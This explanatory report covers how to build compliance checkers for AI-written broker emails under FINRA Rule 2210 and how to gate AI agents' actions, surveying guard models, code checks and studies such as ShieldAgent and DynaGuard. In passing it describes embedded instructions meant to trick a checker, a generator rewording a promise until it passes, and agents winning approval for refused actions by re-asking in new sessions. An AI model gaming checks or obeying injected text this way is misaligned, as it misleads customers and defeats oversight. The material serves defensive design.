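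They also built a working pipeline, FinCheck. One language model splits a regulation into units and another writes the code. The software then fetches the company's figures from a financial database and runs the code on them, and a third component reports the outcome in prose. Code is preferable to a language model's verdict mainly because it gives the same answer every time on the same data and an auditor can read it line by line.

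Two small open models did best. GLM-4-9B led on splitting regulations after further training on the team's data, and Qwen3-8B led on writing code. In earlier trials, much larger models had made mistakes that were easy to overlook. Asked to detect when a company distributed bonus shares, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for any change in the company's capital, whatever the cause. Qwen3-235B wrote checks for data fields that were hypothetical or missing and ignored a column that held the answer. Newer models may avoid these errors, but code that runs without errors can still apply the wrong rule, so an expert has to compare it with the provision.

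The selection of material limits what these results show. Li and colleagues left out highly unusual provisions and the most ambiguous regulations, for which not even expert legal opinion was available. They wrote code only for units that suited it, and the code ran on company data already sorted into columns. A term like "promissory" would have been poorly suited to this approach.

For the broker's email, code can count the recipients and compare dates. It can also combine the answers to the criteria, for instance by reporting a possible violation of paragraph (F) when the answer to criterion 2 is "yes" and no exception applies. A language model still has to answer criterion 2. Similar code can block an AI agent's action, such as a payment.

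### "Fair" and "misleading"

Rule 2210 requires communications to be "fair and balanced" and not misleading. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said such words have an "open texture". They have clear cases, such as the 8% email, and borderline cases on which competent people disagree.

Developers can define a vague term such as "misleading" in advance. For emails marketing a fund, they might define it as "contains a guarantee or lacks the standard risk warning", which a checker can apply consistently and a reviewer can verify in seconds. But an email that includes the full warning, makes no guarantee and shows only the fund's best year would pass, even though it could badly mislead customers. If developers also use the checker's flags to improve the email generator, the generator may learn to satisfy the criterion while misleading customers in some other way.

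The alternative is to ask the language model whether the email is misleading without defining the word. The model might then catch the best-year email, but its answer depends on how it interprets "misleading", and that interpretation may change when the vendor updates the model. A reviewer who disagrees with the answer has no stated test to check it against.

Experts can disagree even when they have written guidelines. When three experts labelled 1,050 exchanges for the FinGuard test set, their initial agreement was 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 exchanges on which they still disagreed, which a broker couldn't do with its own emails.

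FINRA chose the open wording in 2026, when drafting a fourth exception to the ban on projections. Its first version, filed in February, required firms to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions and to disclose whether a projected return was net of fees and why actual results might differ. Several commenters called the reasonable-basis requirement duplicative, burdensome or unclear, and some also objected to the disclosures. In an amendment, FINRA (2026) deleted these requirements and relied on the general standards. It had found no circumstances in which a projection without a reasonable basis could comply with those standards, and it warned that they might still require the deleted disclosures. FINRA also recommended no safe harbours (conditions that guarantee compliance when met) and no set method of calculation, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment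 Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

The checker should keep the question about fees as a warning sign, although a builder who worked only from the final text would drop it. If a projection doesn't mention fees, the checker can cite the general standard and ask the reviewer whether the omission makes the projection misleading. It should not report the omission as a breach in itself, because FINRA removed the duty to include a statement about fees.

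Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, argued in 1992 that detailed rules take more work to write and vague standards take more work to apply, so detailed rules are worth writing when a situation recurs often. A broker that sends thousands of similar emails should therefore write closed criteria for the familiar cases and add one open question for the rest, such as "Would a typical retail customer come away with a wrong idea of the risk?" The agent sends a "yes" to the reviewer with the reason, but a "no" should never cancel a flag from a closed criterion.

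Recording a rule's purpose beside its criteria also helps the model and the reviewer reason about cases its wording doesn't cover. For example, FINRA explains in a filing published by the SEC, the US securities regulator that approves FINRA's rules, that it intends the ban on projections to protect investors.

### Approval, versions and dates

The experts who approve the criteria need the authority to interpret the rule for the firm. At a broker, they might be a registered principal and a compliance lawyer. Before they approve the criteria, each should apply them separately to the same past emails. Where their answers differ, either the criterion is unclearly worded and the builder can fix it, or the rule itself is vague and the reviewer should decide. The record of approval should include any interpretation they relied on, such as FINRA's view that targets count as projections, because FINRA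 can change an interpretation without amending the rule.

The new exception shows why criteria should follow a rule's effective date. The SEC approved the exception on 15 October 2026, but FINRA's *Notices*, a list of its announcements, gives an effective date of 1 February 2027. A builder who updated the criteria on approval would have let brokers send unlawful projections for three and a half months.

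Even an approved change may not take effect. SEC staff approved an earlier version of this exception on 19 July 2024, but one of the SEC's commissioners then suspended the order, according to *SEC Stays FINRA’s Amendments to Advertising Rule* by the Institute for Portfolio Alternatives, a trade association. The checker should therefore record "proposed", "approved" and "in force" as separate states, and only a rule in force should affect a verdict.

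Suppose a broker drafts an email in January 2027 to a dozen wealthy, experienced investors, giving a target return of 8% and the assumptions and risks behind it. The email breaks paragraph (F) if the broker sends it in January, but it may comply in February if the broker has written policies to ensure that such material suits the finances and objectives of its audience. The email doesn't include those policies, so the checker has to look up whether they exist and cover these recipients. The broker must also keep information about the source of the projection.

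An email must meet the rules in force on the day it is sent, so if a rule changes while a draft is queued, the draft needs a second check. The builder must also keep expired criteria for reviewing old emails.

The original email to retail customers fails before and after the change. Mayer Brown explains that the exception generally doesn't cover mass communications, because a firm can't expect a projection to suit the finances and goals of everyone in a general retail audience. The Daily Upside's *Broker-Dealers Can Finally Show Performance Projections* suggests that an email to a defined group of sophisticated clients would probably qualify but broad advertising would probably not. It also quotes a financial adviser's warning that "a projection can start to feel like a promise". As brokers begin to send lawful projections, criterion 1 will be needed to identify any that amount to promises.

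FINRA may change Rule 2210 further, since it also asked for comments by 11 September 2026 on modernising the rule more broadly. If every criterion is labelled with its paragraph number, the builder can find the criteria that an amendment affects, send them back to the experts, and then rerun a stored set of emails under the old and new versions. For the February change, the verdict should change for the email to experienced investors but stay the same for the retail email.

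## Reaching a verdict on a draft output

Once experts have approved the criteria, the checker has to apply them to each draft. The builder can write fixed tests in code, give a general-purpose language model the relevant provisions, use a guard model that takes a policy as input when it runs, or combine these methods. The broker's draft, which says the fund "will return 8% a year with no risk of loss", is a good test case for all of them because it guarantees a return without using the word "guarantee".

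### Fixed tests in code

A fixed test is a few lines of ordinary code that look for something specific. The program removes the email's formatting and splits the text into sentences. It then searches for forbidden phrases (such as "guarantee" or "risk-free"), number patterns (such as a percentage followed by "a year"), and required wording (such as the standard risk warning). When a test fails, the program reports the rule that the builder attached to that test.

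Searching for words or patterns can miss violations and flag acceptable text. A search for "guarantee" and "risk-free" misses the broker's draft. Adding "will return" and "no risk" catches it, but not "Your savings grow by 8% every year, whatever the markets do". A test for any percentage near the word "year" catches both, but it flags the harmless "The fund lost 8% last year". The search for "guarantee" also flags the acceptable warning "Nobody can guarantee a return".

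*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) describes the same weakness in an earlier system that used hand-built rules to compare data-processing contracts with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The system struggled with varied wording and ambiguous legal phrasing, and was hard to extend to new regulations. Machine-learning classifiers later outperformed it on this task.

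Fixed tests are still the best choice when the criterion is about exact wording or numbers. They are repeatable and easy to audit, and they run in milliseconds. If the broker's internal policy bans every percentage return in a retail email, a simple pattern search is a nearly complete check of that policy.

### A general language model with the relevant provisions

A language model can recognise a promise in wording that no one anticipated. But if it works from memory, it may apply a rule that has since changed or cite a provision that doesn't exist, as Das, Deb and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements*, point out. The builder therefore supplies the text of the rules with each draft, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It works as follows:

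1. Ordinary code uses the sender, audience, product and date to discard rules that don't apply.
2. A search program finds the stored provisions closest in meaning to the draft, by comparing their embeddings.
3. The software sends the model those provisions, the criteria, the draft, and any outside facts, such as the prospectus.
4. The model answers each criterion and quotes the passage that decided its answer.
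5. Code combines the answers into a verdict.

Step 2 depends on how the builder split the regulation into passages. Das and colleagues use a language model for this. It separates nested conditions into single statements and replaces words like "it" and "this" with the nouns they stand for, so that each passage makes sense alone. It also marks cross-references to other articles and keeps each exception with the statement it qualifies. If the builder of the broker's checker separated the ban on projections from its exception for price targets, the search might return only the ban, and the checker would flag lawful research reports.

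Step 1 is especially important when the rulebook is large. *Are Two LLMs Better Than One?* (Mishra, Li and Girdhar, 2026) describes a system for checking pharmaceutical content at Roche, where international, regional and national codes overlap. The system narrows the rules by country, then by use case, topic and type of check, so the model never has to read the whole rulebook.

Similarity search can miss rules that a draft breaks by leaving something out. If an email praises a fund without mentioning risk, the search may not find Rule 2210's requirement to balance benefits with risks, because nothing in the email resembles it. The builder should always include the duties selected in step 1 and use similarity search only for supporting material, such as regulatory notices and past decisions.

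For the broker's draft, the model receives paragraphs (B) and (F) of the rule and should identify both the promise and the projection. It should also classify "whatever the markets do" as a promise and pass "Nobody can guarantee a return". Its results are less dependable than those of a fixed test because they may change on a second run.

Asking about all the criteria at once makes errors more likely. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) found that general models do best when they judge one rule at a time, so they used this method to get reliable labels for their training data. A broker with six criteria could make six separate requests in parallel, which costs more but takes little extra time.

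The draft may also contain instructions, such as a line copied from elsewhere saying to treat the message as approved. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in the model's system instruction and the material under review in a separate marked area. It trains the model to treat that area as untrusted and any instruction in it as evidence to assess. A builder can lay out the prompt for checking an email in the same way.

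### Guard models that read a supplied policy

A newer kind of guard model applies a policy that the builder supplies with every request, instead of a fixed list of harms. The model is trained to apply policies in general, so when FINRA changes a rule, the builder can edit the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with weights that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company further trained its open reasoning models to label content under a policy they are given. The models write out their reasoning before giving a label, and the user can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

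OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but early tests suggest that they work best with 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words. Rule 2210 runs to several thousand words, so the broker would have to supply condensed criteria. Each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

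OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually" in a policy. Professional guidance is full of such words, and deleting them would turn a weak recommendation into a strict rule. The builder can instead follow OpenAI's other suggestion and define the ambiguous cases that should go to a person.

DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, handles longer lists of rules. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. They generated conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke each policy. They then trained the models on 40,000 of the resulting examples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets, a third of them with written reasoning. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, rewarding the models for correct verdicts.

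DynaGuard's training policies have a median of three or four rules, but some have more than 80. The policies in the test set, DynaBench, have a median of ten rules, and the longest has 91. DynaGuard can reason before giving its verdict, or it can answer immediately and explain afterwards if asked. For the largest model, answering immediately lowered the average F1 across seven tests only slightly, from 79.7% to 78.4%.

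The Latent Policy Guardrail keeps some of the reasoning but doesn't write it out. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) first trained a "teacher" model to analyse the intent behind a text, then analyse the relevant rules, and finally give a verdict with the numbers of the broken rules. A faster "student" learned to replace the first two steps with ten "latent tokens", which are internal numerical states, and to write only the verdict and the rule numbers. The 40,000 training examples paired each text with a different list of rules so that the student couldn't memorise a list or rely on its order. The test policies have 13.8 rules on average and 91 at most.

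Li and colleagues timed several models on one graphics processor, one item at a time, and averaged the results over two benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 70.2% | 0.23 |
| LPG-4B | 84.5% | 0.75 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 76.7% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model that writes out its reasoning | 71.1% | 8.38 |

The table makes LPG look better than it is, because LPG had trained on material from both benchmarks. On a third benchmark that was new to it, its F1 was 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B. Varying the number of latent tokens in LPG gives a fairer measure of how much reasoning time improves results. With no latent tokens, it scored 68.1% on a modified version of DynaBench. With ten, it scored 72.2% in 0.87 seconds, and with a larger number, 73.5% in 1.34 seconds. Writing the reasoning out in full took almost five times as long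 as using ten latent tokens and scored less than one point higher.

Li and colleagues also found that DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when they reordered the rules in a policy without changing any of them. A builder can easily test for this fault by running each draft twice with the rules in a different order, and can return "cannot tell" if the verdicts disagree. Changing the rules themselves tests whether the model is applying them at all.

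ZeroDrift, a startup, says its Anchor 3.0 model detected more than 90% of violations in a test based on FINRA rules. It also says Anchor matched the overall accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 while running more than 100 times faster and at less than one five-hundredth of the cost. Gillin (2026), in *ZeroDrift launches three models for real-time AI compliance checks*, notes that ZeroDrift published the benchmark itself, although the company says an outside firm supplied the data, which lawyers had labelled. A broker should repeat the comparison on its own emails before relying on these figures.

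A guard model should flag the broker's draft, much as a general model would, if its policy defines a promise by its meaning. It isn't necessarily more accurate. Feng and colleagues measured 83.1% accuracy on DynaBench for GPT-5.2, a general model, and 80.1% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model. The main advantages of a guard model are that it is fast, cheap, and small enough to run on the firm's own computers, so customer data stays within the firm.

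Speed matters for a chatbot that answers customers live, but a retail email has to wait for a principal's review anyway, so an eight-second check delays it no further. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the company's own models when the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce, and explanation quality matters more than speed. It acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A large broker might have that many past decisions by its principals, but after an amendment such as the one due in February 2027, those decisions would reflect the old rule.

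The text being checked can also influence a guard model. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick its gpt-oss-safeguard models into saying a forbidden phrase. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, each less often than the model it was built from. The test used a chat setting, which is not the models' intended use, but a builder should still include drafts with embedded instructions when testing the checker.

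### Combining checkers

The three methods tend to fail on different drafts. The table gives the behaviour one would expect from how they work, not test results.

| Draft | Search for "guarantee" | General model with similarity search | Guard model with a short policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will return 8% a year with no risk of loss" | Misses it | Flags it | Flags it |
| "Nobody can guarantee 8% a year" | Flags it wrongly | Passes it | Passes it, especially if the policy includes a similar example |
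| Praise for the fund with no mention of risk | Misses it | May miss it if the search doesn't find the duty of balance | Flags it if the policy includes that duty |
| A price target that meets the exception | Passes it | Passes it if the search finds the exception | May flag it if the builder left out the exception to save space |

Combining checkers can reduce the number of missed violations if they make different errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of violations, and the software flags an output if either checker does. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of violations. If they miss exactly the same violations, together they still miss 10%, and the second checker only adds to the running cost.

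Real pairs fall in between. If each checker misses a share *p* of violations and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.21, the result is 2.9%, almost three times the figure for independent checkers.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. The next table assumes that each checker misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant items, and that the checkers' errors are independent.

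| The software raises a flag when | Violations missed | Compliant items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two checkers flags | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two checkers flag | 19% | 1% |
| At least two of three checkers flag | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If the checkers all made the same mistakes, every figure in this table would be 10%. A broker worried mainly about missed promises would choose the first arrangement and accept the extra false alarms.

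Checkers can also work in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should examine. This saves time, but the second model never checks content that the first one clears. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those passed to it, the sequence catches about 86%. The first stage therefore needs very high recall, even if that means many false alarms.

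### How often models share their errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.21, measured across ten language models acting as judges. At that level, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. The 0.21 figure covers errors of all kinds on the researchers' tasks, so the broker can't assume it holds for missed violations of Rule 2210.

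*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so agreement on correct answers doesn't make them look more alike. This happened more often with accurate models and with models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. Replacing both checkers with better models may therefore lower each one's miss rate while making the second less useful as a backup.

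Adding a second checker may not help much, even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and "decision models", which return a choice or a probability instead of prose, score texts against a set of criteria. The two types tended to make errors on the same judgments, and running one after the other brought only small gains. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they spent more effort on reasoning. The data could not establish the cause. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training data, and a criterion that relies on an unstated convention. If the cause is an unstated convention, rewriting the criterion would help more than adding a checker.

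Some systems have the checkers discuss their differences. Das and colleagues run two checkers on models from different companies, and a third agent compares their reports and asks them to reconsider where they disagree. This can settle a disagreement, but the third agent has no disagreement to notice if both checkers missed the same violation. The software should save each checker's first verdict, because the verdicts are no longer independent once the checkers have responded to each other's findings.

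Mishra and colleagues use two models, a cautious "teacher" that applies the rules and a more exploratory "student" that challenges the result. A person resolves the remaining conflicts. They report that when checking 120 descriptions of AI systems against the EU AI Act, this method raised recall to 97.5%, from 88.7% with one model. But it still flagged more than half of the compliant descriptions, and because a person was also involved, the whole gain can't be credited to the second model. The team works for Roche and two consultancies and has applied for a patent on the method.

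A broker can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by running both on a set of emails with known violations and listing the ones each misses. If the first checker misses 20 of 200 and the second catches 15 of those 20, the second is worth having. If the second catches only two, the broker would do better to spend the money on a fixed test for the remaining 18, or on a person's time. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend estimating shared errors on a small set of trusted examples and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data.

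### Checkers from the generator's own family

The checking model may also be more lenient towards emails written by a model from the same company, though the evidence for this is mixed.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers, so better quality can't explain the difference. Even Qwen did this, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so a builder can't rely on that to solve the problem.

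*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human judgments as the baseline and subtracts the preference that six unrelated models show for the same text. Most related pairs still showed some favouritism. For one pair with a Llama generator writing in English, this favouritism averaged 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.8).

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference among models for their own output over that of other models. The earlier studies it reviews conflict. In a study of 20 judges that compared answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Another study, in which no judge scored its own output, found that judges favoured output from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. One possible explanation is that models prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. In that case, a checker from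 a different vendor might be as lenient towards AI-written emails as one from the same vendor.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses this by recording how predictable each judge finds each answer, so that its analysis can separate familiarity from family.

All these studies concern which answer a model prefers, and a specific question such as "Does the email promise a return?" leaves less room for taste than an open one such as "Is this email misleading?" A broker can test for leniency by inserting the same violations into emails by its own staff, its generator and a rival model, then comparing the checker's recall on each group. Using a different vendor for the checker is a sensible default because it costs little and may also reduce shared errors, but it doesn't replace this test.

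### Rewriting until the draft passes

Some systems send the checker's explanation back to the generator to prompt a new draft. ZeroDrift's flagship model can rewrite the noncompliant lines itself before the message goes out.

Explaining violations to the model that wrote the draft can produce real corrections. Hoover and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that ordinary code can verify, such as a word limit. Ministral-8B, a small model, followed 57.3% of the instructions unaided and 63.8% when the guard model DynaGuard explained each violation it found and Ministral-8B tried again. Three other guard models brought no improvement. IFEval's own code did the scoring, so the gain can't come from wording that merely satisfied DynaGuard. However, code can verify these instructions because they concern form, and removing a misleading impression is harder than shortening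 a text.

The broker's generator could respond to a flag in several ways:

- It could delete the promise and state that the fund's value can fall, which corrects the fault.
- It could change "will return 8% a year with no risk of loss" to "is built to deliver 8% a year in all conditions", which keeps the promise in words that the checker may not recognise.
- It could leave the promise in place and add a standard risk warning at the end, which satisfies a fixed test for the warning but contradicts the rest of the email.

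Repeated checks make it more likely that a reworded promise will pass. Suppose the generator keeps rewording a promise without removing it, and the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each version. The chance that at least one version passes is 41% after five checks and 65% after ten. In practice, a checker that catches one wording will often catch the next, which lowers these figures. They rise if the generator can use the checker's reasons to guide its rewording.

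Open criteria, such as whether an email is misleading, may be more vulnerable to this than closed ones. Suppose one language model scores a draft for fairness and gives feedback, and another revises it over several rounds. The scores could keep rising while customers still misunderstood the risk in the same way.

To limit the damage from repeated rewrites, the builder can allow only one or two before sending the draft to a person. A second checker, whose explanations the generator never sees, should examine the final version. The human reviewer should receive the first draft and its flag along with the rewrite, even if the rewrite passed, because a changed phrase is much easier to judge beside the original wording.

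## Checking a proposed action before it is carried out

Suppose the broker now lets the generator send emails itself, look up customers' accounts and pay money out of them. The generator is then an agent. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that it gives particular values, such as a recipient and an amount for a payment tool. The checker can still judge the wording of an email with the methods described so far, but checking actions adds further difficulties.

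A checker has to finish reviewing an action before the action starts. A payment to the wrong account may be gone in seconds, and a checker that finds the error afterwards can only help the broker ask for the money back. There is more time to check a draft, because it does no harm until someone sends it.

Whether an action complies can also depend on what the agent did earlier, as with FINRA's 30-day count of recipients, so the checker needs a record of past actions.

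Delay is also a bigger problem. An agent usually can't choose its next step until it has the result of the last one, so a 30-second check on each of 40 actions adds 20 minutes to a task.

### Testing an action against rules taken from documents

In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) describe a checker for agents that use websites. Before the agent starts, GPT-4o, a general language model, extracts policies from documents such as a company handbook and records the scope and source of each. It then turns the policies into logical rules built from true-or-false statements, such as "the payee is on the approved list". The rules can also specify order, such as "never pay before the customer confirms". In further rounds, the model splits compound rules, replaces vague statements with observable ones and merges duplicates, and experts may correct the result. The software then groups the rules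 by the action they restrict.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent works as follows:

1. It identifies the action and retrieves the rules for it.
2. A language model plans how to find out whether each statement in those rules is true, using successful plans for similar actions as examples.
3. The software carries out the plan by searching the agent's history, answering yes-or-no questions and calling content-moderation services.
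4. Code tests each rule against these facts.
5. The software returns a safe or unsafe label, a list of the violated rules and an explanation.

The label doesn't follow directly from the list. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each rule has a weight learned from labelled examples. The software compares the probability of the situation with the action and without it, and each probability rises with the total weight of the rules that hold. The action is safe if:

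*P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ ε

Suppose an action breaks one rule of weight *w* and changes nothing else. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the difference is (1 − e^*w*) ÷ (1 + e^*w*), which is −0.76 for a weight of 2 and −0.05 for a weight of 0.1. With ε set at −0.1, the action that breaks the rule of weight 0.1 still gets a "safe" label. This tolerance prevents false alarms from badly extracted rules, but a broker can't give Rule 2210 a low weight. Its software should stop any action that appears to break a binding rule, whatever the label.

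In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of a web agent that they had attacked in two ways to make it break policies. The ranges below cover both kinds of attack.

| Method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Violated rules found | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o on one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
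| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

The paper gives ShieldAgent's lead over the best earlier method as 11.3% in one place and 10.2% in another. In its published accuracy figures, ShieldAgent averages about eight percentage points higher than GuardAgent, an earlier checker for agents.

The team also had ShieldAgent check a web agent's actions as the agent worked. The share of completed tasks that followed the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for managing software code, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. Chen and colleagues built ShieldAgent on GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and a version built on newer models might do better.

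### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

ShieldAgent relies on language models to establish facts, so it can't guarantee that it will stop a forbidden action. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined written policies for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) without a language model's judgment. The share was highest for the car assistant (17 of 18) and lowest for the medical-records assistant (34 of 57).

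About 95% of the enforceable requirements needed only simple checks. For example, before the airline's agent cancels a ticket, code can verify that it belongs to the customer who asked. The broker's code could verify that a bank account belongs to the right customer, or that a principal approved this exact version of an email.

The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of common sense. Some can be enforced if they are reworded. For example, a rule against offering compensation unless the customer asks for it doesn't define what counts as asking. Code can instead block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That rule is certain to be enforced as written, but it also refuses a customer who asks for her money back without using that word.

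Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with the rules only in their instructions, and again with code that rejected forbidden tool calls.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Task success, instructions only | Task success, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

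When users tried to manipulate the medical agent, violations rose to 62% with the same tools and to 78% with more general tools. The code checks reduced violations to zero in every setting, but this result was guaranteed because the team counted only violations that the code could recognise and reject. For the medical agent, the team coded 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, since most of the others needed medical knowledge the team didn't have.

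Measured task success didn't fall in any setting, even though code kept blocking the agent's calls. The gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, while those for the airline agent could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected call helps because the agent can learn from the error message what was wrong and try a permitted alternative.

The 74% applies to narrow agents with explicit policies, one of which a language model wrote for the study. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security the team reviewed, 61% stated no such requirements. The 74% figure would also be lower for Rule 2210, since most of its criteria require someone or something to read the email.

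### Which policies a gate can enforce

A gate is code that allows or blocks each action before it happens. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out mathematically what a gate can guarantee, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies.

| Policy | What the gate needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list | The list, and a judgment on whether the email contains personal data | Only as reliable as the judgment |
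| Never let a day's transfers to any recipient exceed a cap | A running total for each recipient and a trusted clock | Exact |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | A record of whether the user has revoked access | Exact |

Suppose the daily cap is $10,000 and the agent has already sent a recipient $7,000 that day. The gate would block a further transfer of $4,000 because it would bring the total to $11,000. The gate can enforce the cap only if its records are complete. If employees also pay that recipient through another system, the gate's total will be too low.

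A gate can enforce these policies because each violation happens at a definite step, which the gate can block. It can't enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" this way, because a payment doesn't violate the policy at the moment the agent proposes it. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also stops an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

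The builder may be able to enforce something close to the original policy. A specific action would break the rule "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", and the rule limits the damage to one payment. The broker has a similar problem because it must file a mutual fund email with FINRA within ten business days of first use. A gate on the email tool can't ensure that anyone files the email, but it can stop the agent from reusing it once the deadline has passed without a filing.

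### Judgment over a whole task

Policies such as the ban on emailing personal data need a fallible judgment, and its errors accumulate over many actions. If a share *q* of actions break a rule, the checker misses a share *m* of those, and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least one violation gets through in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*)^*n*

If 1% of payments break a rule and the checker misses 10% of them, the chance is 18% over 200 payments.

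A stricter checker misses less but blocks more legitimate work. Ray tested two small language models that checked the calls of an agent attackers were trying to manipulate. The stricter model cut the rate of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The other model blocked only 12% of calls and had little effect on task success, but it didn't reduce successful attacks by a statistically significant amount.

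Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In a paired test of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and five succeeded only with it. A builder therefore can't predict a gate's effect by scoring recordings of an agent that ran without one, and has to run the agent again with the gate switched on.

*OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guard models for agents that operate a computer's desktop, comparing accuracy on single actions with results over whole tasks. The best guard model classified 324 proposed actions as "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe" with 79.9% accuracy. An agent was then given 45 tasks with harmless instructions but a hazard in the files or settings, such as data it might overwrite. Without a guard, it completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the best guard, unsafe completions fell only to 33.3%, or two fewer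 tasks, and safe completions didn't increase.

The record of earlier actions can mislead a checker. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 small open models as the last check before irreversible actions, such as deleting files and issuing refunds. In one set-up, the model first considered a file whose legal hold (an order to preserve it) had been lifted, so it could correctly release the file for deletion. A few items later, it considered a similar file that was still on hold. The worst-affected model avoided a violation in 47.1% of runs, compared with 94.5% when the earlier file was an ordinary one. For three of the 13 models, this share fell by less than five percentage points.

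Giving the model only a transcript of its past decisions can lead it to copy them. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of this effect in every model the team tested this way. The broker's software should therefore look up the relevant facts, such as the running total or the customer's current permission, and state them next to the proposed action.

Tian and colleagues also found that an agent can get a refused action approved by asking again in a new session. If the checker wrongly approves such a request 5% of the time, an agent that makes 14 independent requests will more likely than not get at least one approved. The software should save refusals across sessions and apply them to repeated requests unless the facts have changed.

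### Duties left undone

Even a perfect check of every proposed action would miss something the agent should have done but never proposed. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines such omissions in programming agents. One agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but didn't make the server reject expired sessions. An old login would therefore have kept working longer than intended, even though none of the agent's actions was forbidden.

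In one set of runs by GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, 56.92% left a duty unfulfilled and 30.00% included a forbidden action. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample included only runs whose code worked, and another language model assigned the labels.

The team then built a test of 240 runs, half of them with duties left undone, and two experienced engineers reviewed the answers. The best existing model found 48.97% of the missing duties. No existing model identified the complete set, without extras, in more than 10.00% of the runs with missing duties. Three existing guard models found at most 5.60% of the missing duties, probably in part because their training focuses on forbidden actions. ObligationGuard, a small model that the team trained on 40,000 synthetic runs, found 57.52% of the missing duties and identified the complete set in 21.67% of cases.

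Duties that arise early in a long task are also easier to miss. Across five general models, average recall fell from 42.82% when the earliest duty arose within four actions of the end to 25.48% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end.

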